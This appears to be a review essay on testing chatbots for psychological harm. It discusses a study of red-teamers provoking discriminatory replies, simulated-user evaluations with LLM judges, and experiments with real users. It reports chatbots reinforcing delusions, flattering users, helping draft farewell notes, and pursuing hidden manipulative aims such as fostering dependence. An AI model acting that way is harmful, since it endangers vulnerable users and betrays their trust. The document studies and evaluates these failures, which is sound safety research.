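| Distress (SUDS) | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Stigma consciousness | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

The increases in distress and negative emotions are large and unlikely to be chance. The fall in collective self-esteem is much less certain. Its *p*-value was 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The study made about ten such comparisons, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. On the collective self-esteem questionnaire, people gave lower ratings of how others regard the group and of their own worth as members of it. Their private opinion of the group did not change significantly.

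Kim and colleagues suggest that individual self-esteem held steady because the volunteers turned their pain into something useful to others. That may be right, but the reported statistics imply that it also fell slightly (*d* ≈ 0.27), and a study of 20 people could easily miss a real change of that size.

The interviews help explain the distress. Many volunteers treated the chatbot's replies as society's opinion because its training data came from society. "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. Some began to wonder whether the discriminatory claims were true. Another volunteer felt helpless and despairing when the chatbot presented the disadvantages of a regional degree as settled facts.

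Volunteers also had mixed feelings about their attacks. One was hurt by the replies but proud of getting them. Another said, "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry." A third felt guilty about inventing experiences of discrimination to make a prompt work. A volunteer whose attempts had all failed felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to get the chatbot to agree that they were inferior. Others felt relieved when the chatbot refused to insult them.

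These accounts complicate the finding in *AURA* that success makes red-teamers feel worse about themselves. In Kim and colleagues' figures, volunteers who reported more effort lost more individual self-esteem (a correlation of −0.58), and those who reported more frustration had a larger rise in negative emotions (0.54). The paper interprets this as a sign that doing the task well harms testers psychologically, but people can try hard and become frustrated without succeeding. Volunteers who were happier with their own university had smaller increases in distress, which suggests that distress depends on how testers feel beforehand as well as on what the model writes.

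Five of the 20 volunteers reacted in ways that worried the researchers, who recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, passive acceptance of the discriminatory replies, shame, exhaustion and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Four found it adequate, and one asked to stop ten minutes early.

Most participants felt positive about the session afterward and were willing to do it again. They had seldom had a safe place to talk about this kind of discrimination, and they found that their experience helped them recognize bias that outsiders might miss. Many felt they were protecting other people. Some of this enthusiasm may reflect how participants were recruited and questioned. All of them had answered an advertisement that warned of offensive content, and they gave their opinions to the researchers who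 had run the session. Wanting more time is also poor evidence that the session did no harm, since a tester may want to go on because the work is absorbing or because the last attempt failed.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effects of seeing the insults, causing them and being their target. Every volunteer experienced all three in the same 45 minutes. A comparison group from regional universities who only read the replies would show how much harm comes from provoking them. A group of graduates from prestigious universities in Seoul who did the full task would show how much belonging to the insulted group matters. Even a calm conversation about discrimination might also raise stigma consciousness temporarily.

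Kim and colleagues did not repeat the questionnaires later. They offered contact details for free counselling for a week, and no volunteer reported sustained distress. This is mildly reassuring, but volunteers had to report distress on their own initiative.

### Changes in the sense of self

Kim and colleagues write that a single session "destabilized participants' group perceptions". This is narrower than identity destabilization, which is a lasting disruption of a person's own sense of self. The study measured a shift, over less than an hour, in how participants thought others saw their group and in their sense of their own worth as members. Their answers about how much the group matters to their self-image did not change significantly (*p* = 0.086).

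The interviews are more relevant to harm to testers. Two volunteers felt that their group identity had overshadowed their individuality and put personal achievement out of reach. They experienced the stereotype as more than an opinion that other people hold. Kim and colleagues describe the feeling as temporary, but the study did not establish how long it lasted or whether it came back.

Knowing where the insults came from did not fully protect the volunteers. Some half believed what they read, even though they had asked for it in a study about bias, after a 20-minute introduction to how AI systems discriminate. This matters for testing models that manipulate people, because testers and their employers may assume that someone who knows it is a test can't be taken in. But the volunteers had met these prejudices many times before, so the study doesn't show whether a tester would find it easier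 or harder to dismiss something she hears for the first time from a chatbot, such as that her marriage is a sham or that she has a cosmic mission.

Kim and colleagues expect repeated sessions to do more serious damage. They cite research in which the effects of stereotype threat build up over time. Stereotype threat is the pressure people feel when they know others expect them to confirm a negative stereotype. But people may also get used to the material. Zhang and colleagues' interviews contain examples of both effects, including a content worker who had become hardened and hypersensitive at the same time. Only repeated measurements of the same testers over months could show which effect is stronger and whether either changes their sense of self.

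Many volunteers described feeling empowered, which is also a change in self-image. One said that the session had motivated them to "wake up and become a better person". But they said this in interviews shortly after the task. Nobody checked later whether the empowerment or the distress lasted, so anyone who discounts the distress for that reason has to discount the empowerment too.

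## What tests with simulated users can show

A *simulated user* is a language model instructed to play a person in conversation with the model under test. Using one spares human testers from writing the messages of someone in despair and from receiving the replies. Simulated users can do much of the work of testers in role, and can repeat it thousands of times. They cannot replace exposed testers, because those testers' own reactions are the evidence.

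### From real cases to a score

The usual method has four steps. Researchers write a persona, a description of a person based on real cases. A language model plays the persona in a conversation of many turns with the model being tested. Another language model, the judge, scores the tested model's replies. Finally, people check the persona and the judge.

Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot encourages people to read too much into coincidences. Researchers collect user reports and find a common pattern: someone notices a coincidence, the chatbot praises their insight, and they start basing decisions on it. The researchers use this pattern to create a simulated user named Ellen, a retired bus driver whose fern drooped before the last two rainstorms. Her persona has her hoping to hear that the fern can forecast the weather, growing surer of it as the conversation goes on, and eventually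 wanting to act on it.

Research teams build personas for more serious subjects in much the same way. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) began with 40 reports of real people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. The researchers extracted the recurring vulnerabilities, triggers and patterns of escalation, and had a language model recombine them into 30 personas that would not identify anyone. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also used 30 personas, made by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky.

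In the next step, a language model plays Ellen. She first mentions the fern, and the chatbot explains that humidity affects plants. By her third message, she says the fern has predicted the weather correctly five times in a row, and the chatbot agrees that it predicts the weather better than the television forecaster. By her sixth message, she has stopped checking the forecast and wants to cancel Saturday's picnic, and the chatbot drafts a friendly note to the guests.

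Researchers can write Ellen's six messages in advance or have a language model generate them during the conversation. Scripted messages give every chatbot exactly the same user, but Ellen will cancel the picnic even after a chatbot has given her excellent reasons not to. If a model generates her messages, she can respond to good advice, but no two conversations will be alike. Weilnhammer's team used generated messages and ran every pairing of persona and chatbot three times to allow for the variation.

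The judge then scores each reply against a written scale. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) gave a reply 0 if it challenged a false belief, 1 if it neither confirmed nor denied it, and 2 if it agreed or elaborated. Ellen's chatbot would get 0 for its remark about humidity and 2 for its praise of the fern. A separate scale covers help with harmful plans. The note to the guests would get 2 on that scale if cancelling the picnic needlessly counts as harm.

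Finally, clinicians read a sample of Ellen's messages and rate how real she sounds. They also score some of the chatbot's replies without seeing the judge's scores, so that the researchers can compare the two. Researchers with access to real conversations may find that Ellen is too direct, because real users mention the fern in passing between two questions about recipes.

Simulation also lets researchers compare users who have the same distress but differ in whether they are deluded, which would be practically impossible with real people. Aquilina and colleagues paired each deluded persona with a twin who had no delusion, and tested six models in conversations of 16 turns. With the deluded personas, the judge found some confirmation of the delusion in 41% of turns from one open model, Llama-3.3-70B, and in 53% to 61% from three smaller ones, but in under 5% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5.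 With the twins, every model stayed below 6%. The models recognized distress about equally often in both versions, but some pointed the deluded persona towards help far less often than its twin, in the worst case by a factor of 4.5.

### Transluce's evaluation

The largest test of this kind dates from August 2026. Transluce, an organization that studies how AI models behave, ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, had released the variants between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours.

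The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often. The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes.

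Transluce defined the behaviours with a working group of more than 30 clinical experts from organizations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, a counselling service. Half of the 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest, including the creative writing, are more exploratory. Transluce checked the simulated users and the judges using human labelling, automated diagnostics and anonymized data from OpenAI and Anthropic about real mental health conversations.

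The data from real conversations are a major strength, because outside researchers can rarely compare their personas with actual users. But the companies that supplied the data were also being tested. Transluce published a template of its contracts with them, along with the personas, transcripts and scores, so others can look for signs of undue influence. Publishing the personas also lets developers train their models on them. Morrin (2026) warns in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that fixed sets of prompts become less useful for testing once this happens.

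The improvement between generations is more reliable than any single percentage. Transluce wrote many of its personas as difficult edge cases, so a rate of 36% does not mean that 36% of real conversations about unusual beliefs go wrong. It could test the older models only through the developer interface, because they were no longer available in the consumer apps where most people had used them. Those apps may have had other safeguards at the time. For the models it could test both ways, Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with sources of help.

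The conversations were also short, averaging about 20 messages counting both sides (a million messages in 50,000 conversations). The donated chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied average 82 messages per conversation and more than 20,000 per user. A model that does well for ten turns may do worse after a month, especially if it has a memory of earlier conversations.

### How well personas and judges hold up

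Weilnhammer's test, SIM-VAIL, is among the most closely scrutinised. It covered 810 conversations, of at most ten turns each, between the 30 personas and nine chatbots. Concerning chatbot behaviour was most common with personas who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It also tended to increase as conversations went on. In the first version of the study, the judge distinguished conversations known to be risky from safe ones almost perfectly, but such clear-cut cases are the easiest to judge.

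Reviewers and editors at *Nature Medicine* wanted more evidence, so the researchers asked 27 clinicians to rate simulated messages and the chatbots' replies without knowing the persona, the chatbot or the judge's score (*Peer Review File*, 2026). Across 491 ratings, the messages averaged 4.14 out of 5 for realism. The clinicians' ratings of the replies correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply was lower, at 0.41.

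By this measure the judge did about as well as another clinician would, but that is a rather low standard. Clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is worrying, partly because the answer depends on the person. One reviewer pointed out that therapists who treat psychosis routinely validate a patient's feelings and present unusual experiences as normal.

Judges are more reliable on narrower questions. In Aquilina's study, the judge's agreement with human annotators (where 0 is the level expected by chance) was 0.72 to 0.82 on whether a reply confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or pointed the user towards help, but only 0.31 to 0.55 on aspects of empathy. The personas had a similar weakness. Two raters with clinical training mostly recognized the intended level of distress in the simulated messages (0.81), but they agreed less with the researchers about which messages contained a delusion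 (0.57).

These checks cover short extracts. The clinicians who assessed SIM-VAIL rated a message together with its reply, but a simulated user can be unconvincing over a whole conversation even if each message is believable. Real users change the subject, go to bed, come back in a different mood and forget what they wrote.

Simulated users spare human testers much of the distressing work, but not all of it. Aquilina's annotators read 180 of roughly 67,000 turns. They still had to read about self-harm and delusions, but none had to write messages on these subjects or spend hours in character.

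### Other ways to build the user

Au Yeung and colleagues' test, psychosis-bench, uses a fixed script, with 16 cases of 12 turns each. A clinician on the team wrote the user's messages, which progress from loneliness or curiosity to an early delusion, then to a fixed belief and finally to a plan of action. The cases form eight pairs. In one case of each pair the user states the belief and the plan openly, and in the other the user hides them in innocent-sounding requests. The eight models tested, since replaced by newer ones, averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2 for confirming delusions. In 51 of 128 runs, the model never suggested that the user seek help.

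The models did significantly worse with the indirect wording. A person in trouble may not say so directly, so a test made up of blunt statements would make a chatbot look safer than it is. Because the script is fixed, the simulated user reaches the plan of action at the same turn even if the chatbot argued well six turns earlier. The late scores therefore show how a chatbot treats a determined believer, but not whether a better early reply would have prevented the plan.

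*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab, covers many more kinds of user. It starts from 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 rewrote each case for 24 combinations of age, gender and income, with five variations of each, which gave 2,160 scenarios. The simulated users grew worse in stages taken from clinical models of each condition. The tests produced 157,054 turns with four chatbots. Of the replies it classified, the judge labelled 37% as making things worse and 53% as improving them.

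This breadth depends heavily on one family of models. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and was one of the four chatbots tested, and the smaller GPT-5-mini was the judge. One co-author with a background in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility. The chatbots did worse with elderly personas, but GPT-5 generated those personas, so the result may not hold for real elderly people. The judge was also given each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could miss harm that builds up slowly.

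The label "worsens" records the judge's opinion that a reply would make harm more likely, and nobody's condition became worse in the tests. The researchers seem aware of this limitation. In *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, an article in *The Atlantic*, Wong reports that one of them described the work as a kind of first step in the absence of better data and good studies of people.

Language models that play patients often reveal too much too soon. Li, Narang and colleagues (*SimAI*, November 2026) tried to fix this by starting from 516 published psychotherapy cases and representing each patient as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events. In one such network, anxiety leads a patient to avoid talking about her problems, which isolates her and makes her more anxious. Some links stay hidden until the conversation touches on them.

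SimAI uses two models. One turns a patient's description into a network, and the other plays the patient. After a practice conversation, the first model tries to reconstruct the network from the transcript alone. Training rewards the second model according to how closely the reconstruction matches the original. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed patients simulated by SimAI and by earlier systems, and on average rated SimAI's the most authentic. The researchers also used SimAI to find safety failures in long conversations between chatbots and vulnerable users.

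The professionals' ratings show that SimAI's patients are convincing in a clinical interview. People may behave differently with a chatbot, and SimAI had little opportunity to learn how because its practice conversations used a simulated therapist. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, instead trained a simulator on up to 160,000 sessions from real users of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. A second model learned to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones, and the researchers used its classifications to make the simulator more lifelike. After three rounds, the second model could hardly do better than guessing.

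The team then compared how often each of Ash's failings, such as dismissing a user's feelings or inventing facts, occurred with simulated and real users. The rates were strongly correlated, which is good evidence that a simulator can predict how a chatbot will behave with the public. General-purpose models that were only told to play a user did not reproduce the negative and resistant behaviour of real users. However, six of the seven researchers work for the company that makes Ash, the study covers only that product, and few outside researchers could obtain so many private conversations.

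### Simulated customers and real ones

The most thorough comparisons of simulated and real users come from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 tasks with the help of an AI agent, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

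The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than the real ones, and they complained less when something went wrong. The difference is clear in GPT-4o, which researchers often use to simulate users.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

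Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Better instructions did not solve the problem in a small trial. When the researchers told a simulator about the differences they had found, some features of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

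Language models also gave more positive feedback than people did. Zhou's team asked people how the conversation had gone and had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how humanlike it was (by 55% of the length of the scale) and higher on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on whether the task had succeeded. Its errors were largest on questions about how the experience felt.

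Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether an agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with real ones. They used 18 retail tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among the American participants, the average gap between the two success rates was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded with 30.8% of real ones. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with real ones.

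Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be a statistical effect. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each, so some probably landed in the hardest group through bad luck. This would not explain the errors on the moderate tasks. Results also depended on which model played the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with one simulated user and 75.9% with another.

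The gap between simulation and reality varied between groups. It averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was also larger for Indians than for speakers of Standard American English. A test that works reasonably well for one group can therefore miss problems another group would have.

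None of these were mental-health tasks, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations. The simulators' cooperative manner seems most likely to carry over, since Zhu's team found a similar lack of resistance when general-purpose models played users of a mental-health chatbot. Larger errors for some groups of speakers may well carry over too, since people describe distress in the way of speaking they grew up with.

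It is harder to predict whether simulated users make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it is. A cooperative simulated customer makes an agent look more competent. Similarly, a simulated user who describes a delusion fully and clearly may make a chatbot look safer, because the danger is easier to recognize. But researchers often instruct personas to escalate, and a persona that keeps pressing regardless of the replies may draw out worse ones than most real users would. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. The drop Transluce found between older and newer models is less likely to be an artefact of the simulation, because it is much larger than the nine-point difference from changing the simulated user in Seshadri's study.

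Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then repeating a small, varied set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Repeating a task with people is easy when it involves returning shoes, but can hurt someone when it involves suicidal thoughts or delusions.

### What a simulated conversation leaves out

A simulation can show how a model responds to a described person, but it cannot by itself show that the conversation would change a real person. The conversation with Ellen, a simulated retired bus driver, is good evidence that the chatbot will praise a fern's weather forecasts and help to cancel a picnic. It is no evidence that a real retired bus driver would believe the chatbot, because the researchers had decided in advance that Ellen would become more certain.

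The limit is easy to overlook when a simulated user seems to get worse. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) simulated Reddit users by giving a language model five of each person's posts to imitate. Some of these people had often posted in communities about paranoia, hallucinations or similar experiences. Over 34 turns with a chatbot, their simulated versions used more and more language associated with delusions, while simulated versions of other users did not.

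The researchers checked the imitation and found that the simulated users' style resembled that of the people they were based on more than that of randomly chosen users. But one cannot tell from someone's style how easily a chatbot could persuade them. A language model that continues a strange conversation in a matching style may produce ever stranger text, whatever the real person would have done. Shimgekar and colleagues state that they make no clinical claims.

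A similar question came up in the review of SIM-VAIL. Weilnhammer and colleagues had described loops in which the chatbot validates a belief, the user grows more convinced and the chatbot validates it again. One reviewer objected that the scores would also rise if the chatbot escalated regardless of what the user wrote, and suggested altering a message partway through to see whether the other side changed course. The researchers added tests of what happens when part of a conversation changes, and the reviewer was satisfied. Such tests can show that a loop exists between two language models, but not whether a human user would follow the same loop.

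Longer simulations would remove some of the other limits. Morrin notes that many tests use about five turns, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. In a 40-turn test by OpenAI, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. Researchers could learn much more about the chatbot by running simulations for thousands of turns, with breaks and memory, but they would still have no human user to examine.

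Even transcripts from real users don't reliably show their state of mind. Morrin, a psychiatric researcher, points out that two people in very different mental states can write similar things, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Morrin recommends measuring how certain people are after a conversation, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how strongly they want to continue and how they sleep that night. A language model playing a user can answer these questions, but its answers would be part of the role and probably too positive.

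A simulation can still support a conclusion about harm if other research shows how the chatbot's behaviour affects people. Half of Transluce's 14 behaviours have a known effect on people in crisis. If a chatbot helps a simulated user prepare for suicide, its developer has enough reason to fix it without exposing a human tester to the same behaviour. When a behaviour's effect is unknown, a simulation alone can't show that it is harmful.

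Identity destabilization is in this second group. A simulation could show that a chatbot keeps telling a persona that her cautious side is a mask. But the persona has no convictions beyond those in her description, so she cannot lose track of which ones were hers. A test that found no problem would be just as limited, because it would cover only the replies the researchers had thought to look for.

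## When real people are needed

A test with exposed testers may find harm only by causing it. The case for asking anyone to take that risk rests on four premises:

1. The question concerns an effect on a person.
2. No existing evidence answers it.
3. A safe study could answer it.
4. The answer would change a decision.

If any of the four is false, researchers should keep exposed testers out of the study. If all are true, the researchers have shown a need, but an ethics board still has to decide whether that need justifies the risk.

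### Judging a reply and being changed by it

Researchers disagree about how much of red-teaming should be automated. Gillespie and colleagues describe one camp that wants to automate the work to spare people its unpleasantness, and another that thinks the "human element" will always be necessary. They lean towards the second camp, because red-teamers have to make judgements about contentious and shifting topics. They also worry that automation will hide the people who still do the work and divert money from their care.

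This dispute is mostly about who should judge a model's replies. A psychiatrist can read a transcript and decide that a chatbot affirmed a delusion without talking to the chatbot. Human judgement could therefore be irreplaceable even if nobody needed to be exposed to the chatbot. Exposure matters only for questions about what happens to the user, such as whether they believe the reply, act on it, return to the chatbot or feel different a month later.

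Some researchers think simulated users can help with those questions too. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes simulated patients who got worse after poor care, and concludes that they work as "harm-detection proxies". Clinicians found the patients' inner reactions and outcomes convincing, which makes the simulation a reasonable warning system. However, even a plausible decline in a simulated patient is still a prediction of what would happen to real patients.

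In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for simulation. They tested AI systems that interview people for research, running the same kinds of study with simulated participants and with 450 real ones. Across 12 measures, the simulated results predicted the real ones with an average correlation of 0.86. But the researchers needed those 450 people to show that the simulation worked, and they left hostile and mentally impaired participants for future work. Checking a simulation of delusional users in the same way would mean experimenting on real delusional users, which the simulation is supposed to avoid.

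A trial at Oxford shows how misleading tests without people can be. In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that they had randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios using either one of three language models or a source of their own choice. Such models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but the people who used them identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the comparison group.

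The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the model sometimes gave misleading information back. The Decoder reports that language models posing as patients did better than the real people. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, argued in a University of Oxford statement (2026) that AI systems need testing with "diverse, real users", just as new medications need clinical trials.

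The trial is good evidence that researchers can't predict what people will do with a chatbot from its abilities. It was also easy to make safe, because the participants were solving problems about imaginary patients and a wrong answer hurt nobody.

### Evidence from conversations that have already happened

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether "AI psychosis" should count as a separate clinical condition, notes that nobody has established a causal link between chatbots and psychosis. Researchers may be able to answer this open question, or a useful part of it, from existing conversations, so the question alone is not enough to justify exposing people to possible harm.

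Researchers can test newer models by replaying donated chat logs to them. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The model under test receives the real messages up to a chosen point and writes the next reply, which another language model scores for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. No user receives the reply, and the next test starts again from the original transcript.

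Longer histories often made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies to suicidal thoughts that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points and romantic or similar behaviour by about six, but had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm.

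Every model did better than the original chatbots on sycophancy, delusions, relationships and helping with harm. Results were mixed on discouraging harm, which GPT-5.4 did in 63.2% of the relevant replies and the small model Qwen3.5-9B in only 5.0%, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots. Part of the improvement on the other behaviours arises because the researchers deliberately picked passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at the same passages would tend to look better even from an unchanged model. On delusion-related behaviour, the original replies scored 86.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, but GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored only 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. The original apps may also have had memory or hidden instructions that the replay lacked.

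Replay removes the need for exposed testers, although eight members of the team had to read the passages. Its main limit is that the user can't respond, so it can show that a newer model would have answered message 40 more sensibly, but not what the user would have written in message 41.

The order of messages in the original logs gives some indication of how chatbots affect users. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (*The Dynamics of Delusion*, 2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from 19 people. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. They separately estimated the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and each side's influence on its own later messages.

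If the influence starts at strength β and fades at rate λ, its strength after *n* turns is β × e^(−λ*n*), and it halves every 0.69/λ turns. The user's influence on the chatbot started much stronger than the chatbot's influence on the user (5.68 against 1.25), but it halved every 0.46 turns rather than every 0.81. After about two turns, the chatbot's influence on the user was larger. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest, which suggests that a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to stay consistent with it. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the statistical model fit the logs significantly worse.

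This counts against the view that chatbots merely echo their users, but it can't establish cause. For example, a worsening manic episode could make a user's messages stranger for days and draw stranger replies from the chatbot, so that the chatbot appears to be influencing the user. Mehta and colleagues write that the best evidence would come from an experiment that manipulates the chatbot's behaviour, but that such a study "would be unethical".

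### Playing a patient once

A person playing a character can respond to what the model says, which a replayed log can't. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used this method sparingly in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. One researcher played Lee, a fictional man with depression, dissociation and social withdrawal, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. The team had consulted psychiatrists and based the character on published cases. Lee came to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and the chatbot took a name, claimed to be conscious and helped collect evidence for his belief.

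The team then gave this transcript to five models as if it were their own earlier conversation, and followed it with test messages, such as one about a plan to stop taking medication. They tested each model with no transcript, the first 50 turns, and the full transcript. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full transcript, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more as the history grew. Together with the replayed logs, these results suggest that a short test can understate one model's risk and overstate another's.

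One researcher's session was enough to test five models and could be used to test many more. The method shares a weakness with any role-played test, because the researcher chose to make Lee grow more convinced. Nicholls and colleagues had only one such conversation, and mostly one reply per model to each message. The study was exempt from ethics review on the grounds that it had no human participants, although a real person wrote the fictional Lee's half of the conversation.

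### Following people who already use companions

Researchers can also observe people who already choose to use a chatbot, which adds little to the risks they take anyway. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 102 users of companion apps for two weeks. In the first week, participants spent about ten minutes a day with a character on an app the researchers had built. In the second, they went without it. They reported their mood during each session and answered a depression questionnaire at the start and at the end of each week.

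Mood tended to rise during a session. Over the week of use, depression scores fell in the most distressed group (23 people) and in a mildly distressed group (10 people). The mildly distressed group's scores rose again during the week without the app, which the paper interprets as a rebound after temporary relief.

The evidence for the rebound is weak. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.040, but the test statistic printed next to it (*Z* = 1.05) corresponds to about 0.29, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. The study also had no comparison group, and people who score high on a depression questionnaire often score lower a week later whatever they do in between. Deng and colleagues had good reasons to exclude people with serious mental health conditions and people who had never used a companion app, but as a result the study can't show how the apps affect the most vulnerable users or how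 people change after they start using one.

Existing users are difficult to study because they differed from other people before they started. Lonely people are more likely to download a companion chatbot, so a link between companion chatbots and loneliness is hard to interpret. Random assignment solves this problem, but it means researchers decide who gets the chatbot.

### Experiments that measured a change in people

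Researchers have run such experiments safely on questions of belief. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. Most of the chatbots had a hidden aim. For instance, someone who wrote that they felt lonely might get a chatbot secretly instructed either to make them depend on it or to help them. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges, and learned about the hidden aim at the end.

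Ratings moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction, though some of this is probably noise, since people rarely place a slider in exactly the same position twice. The researchers then applied existing automated tests for manipulation to the conversations. Eight of the nine scores had no significant relationship with how far the person's belief had moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak one (0.137).

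Language models that had to predict each person's change did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but even the best was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Guessing that nobody would change would have given an average error of about 16 points, so the models were only slightly more accurate for individuals. This supports the premise that answering questions about effects requires people, at least when the effect is a change of belief.

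Other experiments have found changes in people's choices. Shen and colleagues cite work by Sabour and others in which chatbots with hidden manipulative aims moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. A hidden aim alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological tactics. Google DeepMind's much larger experiment on manipulation had a similar result.

Sycophantic chatbots also seem to change people. Moore and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 on this. Cheng and others report in *Science* that sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence, and Ibrahim and others report that it makes dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. These outcomes are closer to psychological harm than a changed opinion about investing is.

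The safeguards that make such experiments acceptable also limit what they can find. Shen's team avoided self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion, and acknowledges that the results may therefore underestimate manipulation where more is at stake. The team also measured beliefs only right after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted. A brief, mild experiment can't reproduce the weeks of intense conversation that preceded the worst known cases, and one that did would be hard to make safe.

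Researchers can avoid assigning people to a potentially harmful chatbot by randomizing a protection instead. They could take people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day and randomly give half of them a less flattering version, or a reminder to take breaks. If those people improved and the others didn't, the original design would be a likely cause of the difference. Nobody would have more exposure than they had already chosen. The researchers would still be watching the comparison group use a product they suspect of doing harm, so they would need a plan for anyone who got worse.

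### What a group without harm can prove

Suppose 20 people test a companion chatbot for a month and none of them is harmed. If each tester's chance of harm is *p*, the chance that none of the 20 is harmed is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 13.9%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, finding no harm among 20 testers does not rule out a chatbot that harms about one user in seven.

For *n* testers, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large (the "rule of three"). The right-hand column of the table gives the chance of at least one case in a group if the chatbot harms one user in 1,000.

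| Testers, none harmed | Highest rate of harm still compatible | Chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

A rate of 0.1% would be tolerable for many products, but chatbots have a great many users. Nicholls and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users and that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. Together, these figures give roughly 630,000 people. Ruling out a rate of 0.07% would require about 4,300 testers with no cases among them.

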